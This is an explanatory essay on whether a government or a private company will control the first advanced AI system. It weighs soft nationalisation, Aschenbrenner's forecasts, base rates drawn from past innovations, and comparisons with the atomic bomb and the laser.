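# Will a government or a private company control the first advanced AI system, and how does state surveillance affect secret projects?

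## What does it mean to control an advanced AI system?

Private companies build the most capable AI systems. Many writers have doubted that governments will allow this to continue once a machine can do nearly all the intellectual work of human experts, since such a machine would matter to armies as much as to businesses. The debate predates OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that now lead the field. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, compared restraining human-level software with restraining nuclear weapons. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), asked whether governments would build AI first. Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that states could watch promising projects and nationalise them. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation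 of AI*, quotes the passage and finds it politically naive.

None of these authors was writing about an actual contender to build advanced AI, but in December 2026 there are several. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the leading frontier developers, meaning the organisations that train the most capable models of their time: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. All five are private in the sense that no state owns or runs them. (Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and OpenAI has not yet done so, but both are private in this sense.) Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to universities alone. That count rests on a hand-picked list of known models, so it would miss a classified government programme.

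### The thing to be controlled

An advanced AI system is an AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. Earlier definitions differ slightly. Shulman wrote of software at least as capable as skilled humans, while Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote of programs that could substitute for people in almost every field, including AI research. The ability to do AI research matters most because a system that has it can help design its own successor, which could lead to very fast progress, called an intelligence explosion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the models of late 2026 help to prove theorems and find software flaws faster than people can. These models do not yet match top experts at nearly all intellectual work.

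Building a model takes skilled people, data and a great deal of compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. In a training run, these chips process a huge amount of text and other material and gradually adjust the numbers inside the model to improve its output. The run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

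Training the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, far beyond what a desktop computer can do. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a standard unit, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, one chip would need about 40,000 years, and finishing in 100 days would take some 145,000 chips. A longer run needs fewer chips, but only up to a point, because chips and methods improve so fast that a later run on better equipment would overtake a slow one. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months, which would still require more than 50,000 chips.

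The big run is also only the last step. Companies first test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that this earlier work uses more computing power than the final run. A government that decided only whether the final run could go ahead would therefore have no say over most of the research.

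A training run produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, explains that the weights encode what the model has learned, and that some developers guard them and let outsiders use the model only through an interface. Sella Nevo, who led a study on protecting weights at the research institute RAND, described them in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* as the "culmination of many different costly prerequisites". Anyone who copies the file gets the result without paying for the research, which is why RAND calls the weights an AI company's "crown jewels". A thief, or a state, would still need people able to improve the copy and chips to run it on. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

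### Decision rights

A company can control an AI system without owning the chips it runs on. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The two companies own very little of this hardware. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, but these owners do not choose what OpenAI trains on it.

Control is better understood as the power to make most of the important decisions about how a system is developed, who may use it and for what. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly argues that the word "nationalisation" obscures the real issues, which are custody of the system, authority over its release, access to it and "ultimate decision rights".

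A yes-or-no answer requires a threshold. A reasonable one is that a government controls an AI system if it can make at least half of the important decisions about the system's development and deployment. Ordinary regulation doesn't give a government that much control. A joint project with a company or an ally counts as government-controlled if the government can still make at least half of those decisions, regardless of who holds the patents.

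"Half" can't be measured precisely because decisions differ in importance. A veto over switching a system on may matter more than a hundred choices about how to train it. The word "can" is harder to define. Any government with a police force could send officers into a data centre on its own territory. If that were enough, states would already control every company, and the question of government or private control would be settled. Control therefore requires that officials can make the decision now, under existing arrangements, and that the people running the system will carry it out.

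Control may also be divided so that no one holds even half of it. The Cairo Review describes a 2026 dispute over the release of an Anthropic model in which, according to press reports, Amazon's cloud business warned US officials. If the developer, the company that hosts the model and the government each hold part of the decision, the developer does not necessarily control the system just because the government does not.

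### A scale with four steps

There are four main levels of state control between leaving a company alone and owning it.

| Step | What the government can do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Learn what the company is training and test the results | Everything |
| Permission | Block or delay a release and say who gets access | What to build, and how to use it in-house |
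| Direction | Set the aims of training, vet staff, allocate computing capacity | Daily management and ordinary business |
| Ownership or operation | Own the company or its key assets, or run the project with state employees | Only what the government delegates |

Soft nationalisation is growing government direction of a company that stays in private hands. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will follow a similar path, nationalising companies outright only as a last resort, after a crisis or if milder measures disappoint officials.

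On this scale, visibility clearly gives a government less than half of the control, and direction clearly gives it at least half. Permission is harder to place. A veto over public release would give a government a great deal of power over most products, but the most consequential use of an advanced AI system may be AI research inside the company that made it, which requires no release. Parekh reports that OpenAI already has an internal model stronger than anything it sells. A government that can only block a release can't stop such internal research. If internal use also requires its permission, it comes much closer to control.

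### Hard cases

When a privately owned defence contractor builds a bomber, the air force directs the project by setting the specification, deciding who else may buy the aircraft and requiring security clearances for the people who build it. The same company may also sell airliners, over which the air force has no say. Control therefore applies to a particular system, not to a company as a whole. An AI developer could likewise run a classified model under government direction alongside its own commercial chatbot.

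In the reverse case, the US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, as the Cairo Review mentions, but does not run the company. A minority shareholder gets some votes and a share of the profits, but neither lets it tell the engineers what to design. Such part-ownership does not belong on the scale, even though it sounds close to the top. Any special right attached to the shares, such as a veto, would matter.

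Suppose instead that a company needs an export licence before foreigners may use its model. Formally, the state decides only about customers abroad, and the company decides the rest. In practice, the state's power may be broader, depending on the business. A company that serves one model worldwide over the internet and employs foreign researchers may be unable to separate foreign users from domestic ones. Without a licence, it would then have to withdraw the model altogether, so the state would in effect control whether the model is released at all.

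The last case is a company whose biggest customer is the army. Money buys influence, and Carrigan criticised Bostrom partly for writing as if technology companies were not already bound up with the national security state, which they are. But a customer can only make requests, and a supplier can refuse them and lose the sale. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review interprets the resulting dispute with the Pentagon as a fight over who sets such limits. The credibility of a refusal depends on the company's finances. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year, which makes it easier for Anthropic to turn a buyer away than for a shipyard with one client. When losing the customer would ruin the company, a request is hard to tell from an order, and the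 case moves towards direction without any change in the law.

### Building it and holding it

A government could control the first advanced AI system without having built it. Tomasik's essay doesn't quite separate building from controlling. Under a heading about whether governments will build AI first, he expects the US military to confiscate a project from Google or Facebook unless the military is already ahead in secret. If a company trains the system and the military seizes it four weeks later, the company built it first but the government controls it. Two forecasters could agree on all of these events and still disagree about who controlled the first system, because one meant the day it was created and the other meant a month later.

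An intelligence service that secretly copies a system's weights can use the system, but the company keeps its own copy and still makes its own decisions. To control the company's system, the state has to take over the company's decisions or its data centres, and it cannot do that unnoticed.

How much the interval matters depends on how fast AI progresses once the system exists. In a comment on KatjaGrace's (2014) online reading-group post, *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that a company that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to lose its assets to force than to succeed in seizing everyone else's. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in what AI can do. Shulman and Armstrong show why that exception is serious: during an intelligence explosion, a rival only a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind. They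 had states in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a company and its own government. If AI sped up research tenfold, a company left alone for one month would gain ten months of progress at the old pace. If progress is slow, who controls the system in the months after its creation matters much more than who built it. With very fast progress, the builder might be able to resist by the time the government tries to take control.

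### Which system is "first"?

The order in which countries acquired nuclear weapons was clear, because each country's first test was a single event and years separated one from the next. Shulman and Armstrong date the first tests of the first five nuclear powers to 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964.

The situation in AI is less clear. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best models whose weights anyone can download with the first closed models to reach the same scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. There may be no gap at the very top. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index Raschka used, but Parekh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are level on Epoch AI's index.

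These are release dates, and Raschka adds that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An advanced AI system could exist for weeks before its makers had tested it enough to know how capable it was, and for longer before anyone outside knew. A model also won't surpass human experts in every field at once. One company's system might surpass the best mathematicians in March and the best biologists in August, while a competitor's does so in the opposite order, and the phrase "nearly all intellectual work" does not settle which company was first.

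If the gaps stay at a few months and progress stays gradual, it is more useful to ask who controls the few leading systems, and the answer may be a mixture of companies and states. Nobody fully controls a model once its developer publishes the weights, because neither the developer nor any government can take back the copies. By Raschka's count, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of the first closed model with the same score. Any company or state with exclusive control over that level of ability would have lost it about two months after the closed model's release.

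## Why do some people expect governments to take control?

The expectation that states will end up in charge depends on five claims:

1. An advanced AI system will matter decisively to national security.
2. Governments will see this before anyone has built one.
3. They will want to direct the work, not just buy the result.
4. They have the means to do so.
5. They will act in time.

Writers who expect a takeover often combine several of these claims. The claims are easier to judge separately, because several plausible steps can still be unlikely to all be true. If each claim were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three. Governments might also take control for other reasons, such as public anger over lost jobs, so the overall chance of a takeover could be higher.

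The most detailed recent version of this prediction comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an advanced AI system.) He insists that he is mainly forecasting what the US government will do, regardless of what anyone wants, and he gives enough dates for others to check the forecast.

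### A decisive lead

AI-guided weapons are only a small part of the military case for government control. Shulman and Armstrong point out that a country that falls behind in drones can still deter its enemies with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worry instead that an intelligence explosion could put one state several technological generations ahead. That lead might let it safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, which no single new weapon is likely to allow. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but keeping it would have required a huge loss of lives and resources. They think an AI leader could make its monopoly permanent with far smaller losses.

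Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the military value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and about as large as the coalition's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead.

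He also expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a speed-up of at least ten times. At ten times, a lead of two to three years would open a gap as wide as the one in the Gulf, which fits his estimate of "a year or two or three". He adds that months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid, but this is a much stronger assumption. Raschka found a gap of about three months between the best closed models and the best Chinese open one. For a three-month lead to equal 25 years of progress, research would have to run a hundred times faster than now, and factories would have to keep up. A short lead could more plausibly matter in hacking, which needs no factories.

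Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable even nuclear-armed submarines. But an attacker would have to be confident of disabling nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, since a few surviving missiles can destroy several cities. So nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive.

However, officials' belief in this claim is enough to support a prediction about governments. The US government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that the country is in a race for superintelligence and that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will gain economic and security benefits. That is a weaker belief than Aschenbrenner's. Companies can build and export an ecosystem, whereas a government would probably not want to share a weapon that could disarm Russia.

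### Seeing it coming

Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same pattern as Covid, with a long period of neglect and then a sudden government response. In late February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national output. With AI, he expects scientists and executives to come to agree that superintelligence is close, and officials to follow them. A few frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, would speed up this shift.

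Something close to that demonstration has happened. Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that the company and the Trump administration at first tried to restrict access to it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Defence against AI-enabled hacking then became a national security priority. In June 2026 Trump had the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as frontier models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that a company can also ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. Officials can therefore learn about some systems before they are finished, if companies ask.

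But officials reacted to something that already existed, and experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar models or would have them shortly. The main worry about governments that understand too late is that the technology may have already spread by the time something finally convinces them. That depends on the order in which AI acquires its abilities. If AI could do many ordinary jobs several years before it could do AI research, the economic shock would give governments time to restrict the largest data centres. They would have little time to act if the same models learned to do both at about the same time. The models of late 2026 already help with mathematical proofs as well as hacking, which looks more like the second case.

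A model that breaks into computers is also easier to notice than one that speeds up research, because break-ins have victims who complain. A company that uses a model to improve its next model produces no such evidence outside its own offices.

### Directing the work or buying the result

Aschenbrenner gives two main reasons why officials would direct the development of superintelligence, even though armies buy a great deal of technology without doing so. The first concerns who would command it. He finds it absurd that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and compares this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He notes that American companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one.

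His second reason is that he doubts any company could stop Chinese spies from stealing its model weights if those were their top target. He thinks only the state can provide the necessary vetting, monitored workplaces and guarded data centres. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). In the same memo he called for deeper partnerships with the companies, so a state can evidently help guard a system without controlling it.

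Tomasik has a shorter argument for predicting military confiscation. He reasons that because AI threatens national security, only very naive militaries would leave it in private hands indefinitely. His argument leaves out the less drastic responses that a government might try first.

Critics of Aschenbrenner answer that the same reasoning would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. No modern army can fight without electricity, steel, explosives or computers, yet private firms developed and still supply most of these, with the state as one buyer among many. Governments didn't need to own the whole industry because they could keep the last few steps secret. A rival with plenty of power stations and jet engines still can't build a stealth bomber without the design and the engineers who understand it. These critics see nuclear weapons as the exception and AI as more like electricity,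 which becomes a weapon only when someone combines it with secret data and other equipment. Some evidence for this came in 2024, when GPT-4 alone could solve about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, while Devin, a product that adds tools and instructions to a model, solved 14 to 23%.

The comparison with electricity has weak points. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster of specialised chips, much as a bomb takes enriched uranium, whereas electricity never depended on an input that one state could withhold from its rivals. Stolen model weights are also a finished product, not just a raw material. The extra equipment matters less as models improve, because a system that matches top experts at nearly all intellectual work could write most of the missing software itself.

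These replies work better against electricity than against computing, because advanced chips also have a bottleneck and armies depend on them. The US government has responded by restricting who may buy the chips, while private companies still design and make them. A bottleneck makes government control possible, but governments have often used it only to license exports.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard on Philipp Dubach's website, gives a reason to distrust them. States could keep the bomb to themselves because it needs uranium-235 or plutonium, which few can obtain, but anyone can copy model weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek also came close to leading American models in January 2025 by using published research and reverse engineering. If rivals can catch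 up this way, officials have less to gain from securing the laboratories.

A government can also gain influence over AI companies without seizing them. It can demand reports on large training runs, post permanent inspectors in laboratories as regulators do at nuclear plants, approve customers, or insist on board seats. People who expect soft nationalisation think Washington will add such measures one at a time, as events seem to require them. Full ownership would be far harder. Google and Meta are among the world's most valuable companies, and their AI laboratories are closely tied to the rest of their operations. A seizure would bring lawsuits and frighten investors, and it could slow the research the government wanted to protect. Milder measures might give the government most of the security it wanted.

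This is a good argument against expecting the government to take over AI companies by force. Aschenbrenner largely agrees with it, saying that The Project need not be literal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Soft nationalisation makes some state involvement very likely, but it also makes it less certain that governments will end up making more than half of the decisions, because officials can stop at a few rules if those satisfy them.

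Competition with China can push a government toward taking control of AI or away from it. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States would try to prevent dangerous AI. They agreed that it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then get there first. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks used similar reasoning in May 2026, when Trump was about to sign an order that included a 90-day review of new models. They phoned to say that the review would slow American companies against China. He called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, according to R&D World. In the version he signed in June, he asked companies to hand over models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

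The administration also says it prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The vice president praised this approach in September 2026, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A government that thinks its companies are winning the race has a reason to leave them alone. It might change its mind if they fell behind or if one of them refused to help.

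Other motives could lead the state to intervene even without a military emergency. In March 2026 the head of Palantir, which sells software to armies, warned that an industry that takes away office jobs and also refuses to work with the military is inviting nationalisation (Slashdot, *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). By July Trump was talking about a public stake in AI companies, and OpenAI was reportedly discussing a share of 5% (Masnick, 2026, *nationalizing*). In October *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argued from the left that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. So far these pressures have produced more talk of sharing the profits than of directing research.

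### Money, skill and staff

Tomasik thinks governments will probably dominate AI development in the long run. He cites a remark by Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, that governments "are likely to out-resource any private company" once they get serious. Altman made the remark in brackets in his 2015 blog posts *Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, which he wrote before OpenAI existed. He was making a narrower argument for regulation, and proposed that companies show regulators what their systems could do. According to Cassel in *Sam Altman wonders*, Altman said in 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but he doesn't seem to think it likely.

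The remark is surely right about what the United States could spend. Stargate, the data-centre plan of OpenAI and its partners, would cost $500 billion over four years. A government response on the scale of Covid, a tenth of national output, would cost around $3 trillion. Actual government spending has been much smaller. The CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chip-making, provided about $50 billion, a tenth of Stargate's total. Chips and power stations also take time to build, so a government in a hurry would need the ones that companies already have.

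Tomasik concedes that the US government as a whole is slow and incompetent with computers, but he thinks that parts of it, such as the NSA and the military research agency DARPA, are at the cutting edge. He also thinks the government has a strong record when it really tries, citing the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. These all succeeded, so they don't show how often such efforts fail. The B-29 bomber may be a more useful example. Boeing built it during the Second World War, and Aschenbrenner notes that it cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. The air force got the aircraft it wanted without having the skill to build it. If governments can direct skilled companies in this way, their own clumsiness with software is a smaller obstacle than it seems.

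A government would find it harder to command AI researchers than to control their computers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 700 employees threatened to resign, and the board took him back within five days. Researchers could threaten a government in the same way, especially if it imposed the extreme vetting, constant monitoring and reduced freedom to leave that Aschenbrenner has in mind for the core team. Many of the best researchers are foreigners, who might fail the vetting or go home.

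This threat would be weaker if a government directed all the leading developers at once. The OpenAI staff had jobs waiting for them at Microsoft, but staff would then have fewer places to go. Their bargaining power also shrinks as AI takes over more of the research. Aschenbrenner expects AI to have replaced most of a laboratory's employees by the time its chief executive could threaten the state. A government that stepped in early would therefore need the staff's goodwill much more than one that stepped in late. This is another reason to expect soft measures first, since they let staff keep the same jobs and pay. The government also has legal powers it can at least threaten to use, and officials have already suggested using a 1950 law against Anthropic.

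### Acting in time

Aschenbrenner admits that the government will be late and clumsy, as it was in his account of the Manhattan Project. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939. Officials formed a committee on uranium, and Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full effort began in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter.

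AI can improve a lot in two years. When Aschenbrenner published his essay, a leading model could answer 60% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. By May 2026 the best score was 94%, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Covid is the more hopeful precedent because governments responded within weeks, but they know how to close schools and send out money, and organising a research programme takes longer.

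The US government has recently moved faster than it did in 1939, though on a much smaller matter, a scheme for frontier AI models that companies join voluntarily. Trump cancelled the first signing of the order on 21 May 2026 and signed a revised version on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to do their part of the work, so the deadline fell about ten weeks after the cancelled signing.

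Building a rival system takes years, but a government might take over a finished one in days if the developers, data centres and courts are all on its territory. Officials could also prepare quietly, long before they needed formal powers, by visiting the leading companies and asking to be kept informed. This is why many people find it hard to imagine a government standing aside while a company runs a superintelligence.

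A government that waits until the last moment to take control may act too late. By then, several companies may have similar systems, the weights may have leaked, or the developer may be advancing fast enough to resist. Tomasik himself accepts that an AI's abilities could leap suddenly and that developers could stay hidden or move to a safe haven abroad.

### Aschenbrenner's predictions so far

Most of his deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so a score in December 2026 is provisional.

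| Prediction | Deadline | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | Mid-2026 | Deadline passed; not confirmed |
| A frightening demonstration of AI | None given | Happened, with Mythos |
| A sombre Washington debates an AGI Manhattan Project | About 2026–27 | Partly; still open |
| Defence-contractor ties between laboratories and the Pentagon | 2027–28 | Partly; still open |
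| A government AGI project in some form | 2027–28 | Not yet |
| The core research team moves to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet |
| The leading laboratories merge | 2027–28 | Not yet |
| Congress appropriates trillions | 2027–28 | Not yet |
| A coalition of democracies forms | 2027–28 | Not yet; allies have drifted apart |

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes a prediction that AI secrets would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. It is hard to tell whether this came true because a successful theft might stay secret. What is publicly known about the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that it didn't need stolen secrets.

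The partial successes seem to involve less government control than their names suggest. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission in language that recalled the Manhattan Project. It brings together 15 federal agencies, companies and national laboratories, but its purpose is to use AI for science, not to build AGI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). This brings the companies closer to being defence contractors, but under these terms the military uses their products and does not set the aims of their research.

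In September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order (2026) proclaims an era of "Super Intelligence". A few days later he put the director of national intelligence in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", a name that sounds like something from Aschenbrenner's essay. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the vice president and the treasury secretary are also members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the job as reaching out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others.

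Other events have gone against Aschenbrenner. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records that the United States loosened its export controls on AI chips between May 2025 and January 2026, although he had expected it to tighten them, and that it treated allies as parties to bargain with. The same scorecard finds that most of his forecasts about technology and energy had come true or were on track by May 2026. That contrast counts against him more than any single miss, because he expected leaps in AI ability to make the government step in. The leaps came roughly on schedule, but the government mostly responded by buying models and asking to test them.

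Two years remain, and he always expected the change to be sudden. In the spring of 1941, a similar table would have made the Manhattan Project look unlikely.

### Where the doubt lies

The claims about importance and means are strong. Officials already treat AI as a matter of national security, though few of them imagine a country using it to disarm its rivals. A large state also has the money and the police to control a company within its borders. The claim about foresight is only moderately strong, because governments now watch for dangerous models but look mostly for dangers they have already encountered.

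The main doubts are whether governments will want to direct the work and whether they will do so in time. It is hard to be confident of both, because gradual progress would give them years to act but let them settle for tests, contracts and export rules, while sudden progress would give them a strong reason to take charge but perhaps only weeks to do it. A government is most likely to take control if the pace is somewhere in between, after a shock much worse than Mythos and while the leading systems still depend on a few large data centres within its reach.

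## What do past technologies and forecasts suggest about the odds?

One way to check these arguments is to look at similar past cases. Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of those cases that turned out a certain way, and then adjust it for whatever is special about the case at hand. They call the set of cases they pick a reference class. Picking one for AI is hard because a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work does not fit neatly into any of them.

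### Counting past innovations

One list made for this purpose has 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023 (at least one counts as a half). It includes general-purpose technologies that spread across the whole economy (such as the computer), ambitious technologies that scientists openly set out to build, and dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and hostile applications. An innovation scores 1 if the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about it, and 0 otherwise. The threshold for controlling an AI system is the same. An innovation gets a fraction if several groups developed it under different arrangements.

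| Innovation | Year | US government control |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 1886 | 0 |
| Digital electronic computer | 1943 | 0.33 |
| Laser | 1960 | 0 |
| First synthetic virus | 2002 | 1 |
| First synthetic bacterial genome | 2010 | 0 |

These five scores add up to 1.33 out of 5, or 27%. The whole list adds up to 7.7 out of 27.5, or 28%. With so few cases, the margin of error would run from about 15% to 47% even if they were a random sample of important innovations.

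Rates based on smaller groups are even less stable. Only two of the five innovations in the table date from after 2000, and one of them, the synthetic virus, is counted as government-controlled, so the rate for recent innovations is 50%. But university scientists made the virus with Pentagon money, and if that funding doesn't amount to control, the recent rate is zero.

The full list allows somewhat better comparisons:

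| Reference class | Cases | Under US government control | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All innovations | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Projects costing over $1 billion | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The costs are scaled to the size of today's economy. Both differences are in the expected direction, since governments spend more on research in wartime and few other organisations can afford the largest projects. But a gap as large as the one between war and peace would arise by chance about one time in three, and reclassifying one of the expensive projects would change their rate by more than 12 percentage points. AI is expensive, so it seems reasonable to give the expensive projects extra weight, but tripling their weight raises the overall rate only to about 31%.

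In the list, state control peaked around 1945 but shows no clear decline otherwise, even though the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings have no obvious successors. The American share of the world's research spending has probably fallen, though less than some official figures imply. A congressional report said it fell from 69% in 1960 to 31% in 2020, but the 69% figure seems to come from a misread chart that covered only the G7 countries. Among seven of the world's largest economies, the American share fell from 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020.

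Choosing different cases changes the answer much more. Anderson-Samways and Delaney compiled a list of 35 innovations for *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), a forecasting study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The US government led 40% of the general-purpose technologies, 57% of the dual-use ones, 63% of the ambitious scientific projects and 78% of the megaprojects, which cost more than 0.1% of national output. It led only 23% of the historic developments in AI. A forecaster could therefore start from 28% based on all innovations, 57% based on those with military uses, or 23% based on the AI developments, which are the most recent and most similar cases.

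Much of the difference arises because Anderson-Samways and Delaney left out technologies that other countries developed or helped to develop, such as the automobile and the steam engine. The US government could hardly have controlled a car that Karl Benz built in Mannheim, so including it lowers the American rate. Without the automobile, the rate for the five innovations in the first table rises from 27% to 33%. The 28% figure is therefore a starting point for the chance that the US government controls the first advanced AI system, wherever that system is built. The starting point should be higher for someone who assumes that an American organisation will build it.

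### Is the coding too loose?

Critics of the 28% figure object to how the list scores technologies. It treats the aeroplane as private because the Wright brothers had no government job, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were all working for the state by the Second World War. It gives the government no credit for the human genome, although the US government started the Human Genome Project, directed it and paid for much of it. The entries also vary in breadth, from nanotechnology to a single experiment on a virus. The critics add that, by the logic applied to the aeroplane, AI already counts as private because academics invented neural networks decades ago.

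The aeroplane and the genome entries both understate the government's role, and scoring both as 1 would raise the overall rate from 28% to 35%. The usual defence of mixing early inventions with finished products is that it may be a fair approximation, since nobody knows whether the most important stage for AI will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods. That defence is less convincing because the errors go in the same direction, and because we know something about the stage. Neural networks already exist, and what remains is mostly expensive development by large organisations, which looks more like building bombers in 1943 than like flying at Kitty Hawk in 1903.

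### The atomic bomb

In September 1942 the US Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of the Manhattan Project. His officers chose the sites, bought the land and decided which methods of making bomb material to pursue. They lacked most of the necessary skills, so they hired organisations that had them. The chemical company DuPont designed and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Kodak's subsidiary Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

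More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its height. Most worked for contractors, and most didn't know what they were making, though Soviet spies still got in. But no contractor could stop the project, sell the result or refuse its use. The army tested the first bomb in July 1945, less than three years after Groves took over, and the president decided what to do with the weapon.

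In the Manhattan Project, as with the B-29, private staff did most of the work while the government kept control. The project also shows how hard it is to classify workers as government or private. By one count, contractors completed only 22% of the innovations that the US government controlled, but that count treats Manhattan Project staff as government workers, while treating the university engineers who built ENIAC, an early computer, under an army contract as outsiders.

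### The laser

In 1958 the physicists Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow published a description of how a laser might produce an intense, narrow beam of light, and several laboratories raced to build one. The Pentagon's research agency gave about $1 million to TRG, a small company where the inventor Gordon Gould had his own design. That was more than three times what TRG had asked for. The Pentagon also classified the work. Gould couldn't get a security clearance because he had once belonged to a Marxist study group, so he could not work freely on his own invention.

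Theodore Maiman built the first laser in May 1960 at the research laboratories of Hughes Aircraft in California. He used a small ruby rod and a photographer's flash lamp, and spent roughly $50,000 of the company's money. Hughes was a major defence contractor, but the government had not ordered the laser and could not stop others from copying it, and other laboratories soon built their own. The armed forces later used lasers to guide bombs, and private companies used them in telephone cables, shop scanners and music players.

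### Which case is AI more like?

AI resembles the atomic bomb in scale, military importance and dependence on a few large sites that a government can find and guard. Data centres are much harder to hide than the flash lamp and ruby used in the first laser. A rival power is also working on AI, just as the United States believed Germany was working on the bomb.

In other respects AI is closer to the laser. Private companies started the race with their own money, much of the science is public, and several groups are only months apart. Many of the best researchers might have trouble getting a security clearance, as Gould did. AI also has civilian customers, which the atomic bomb did not.

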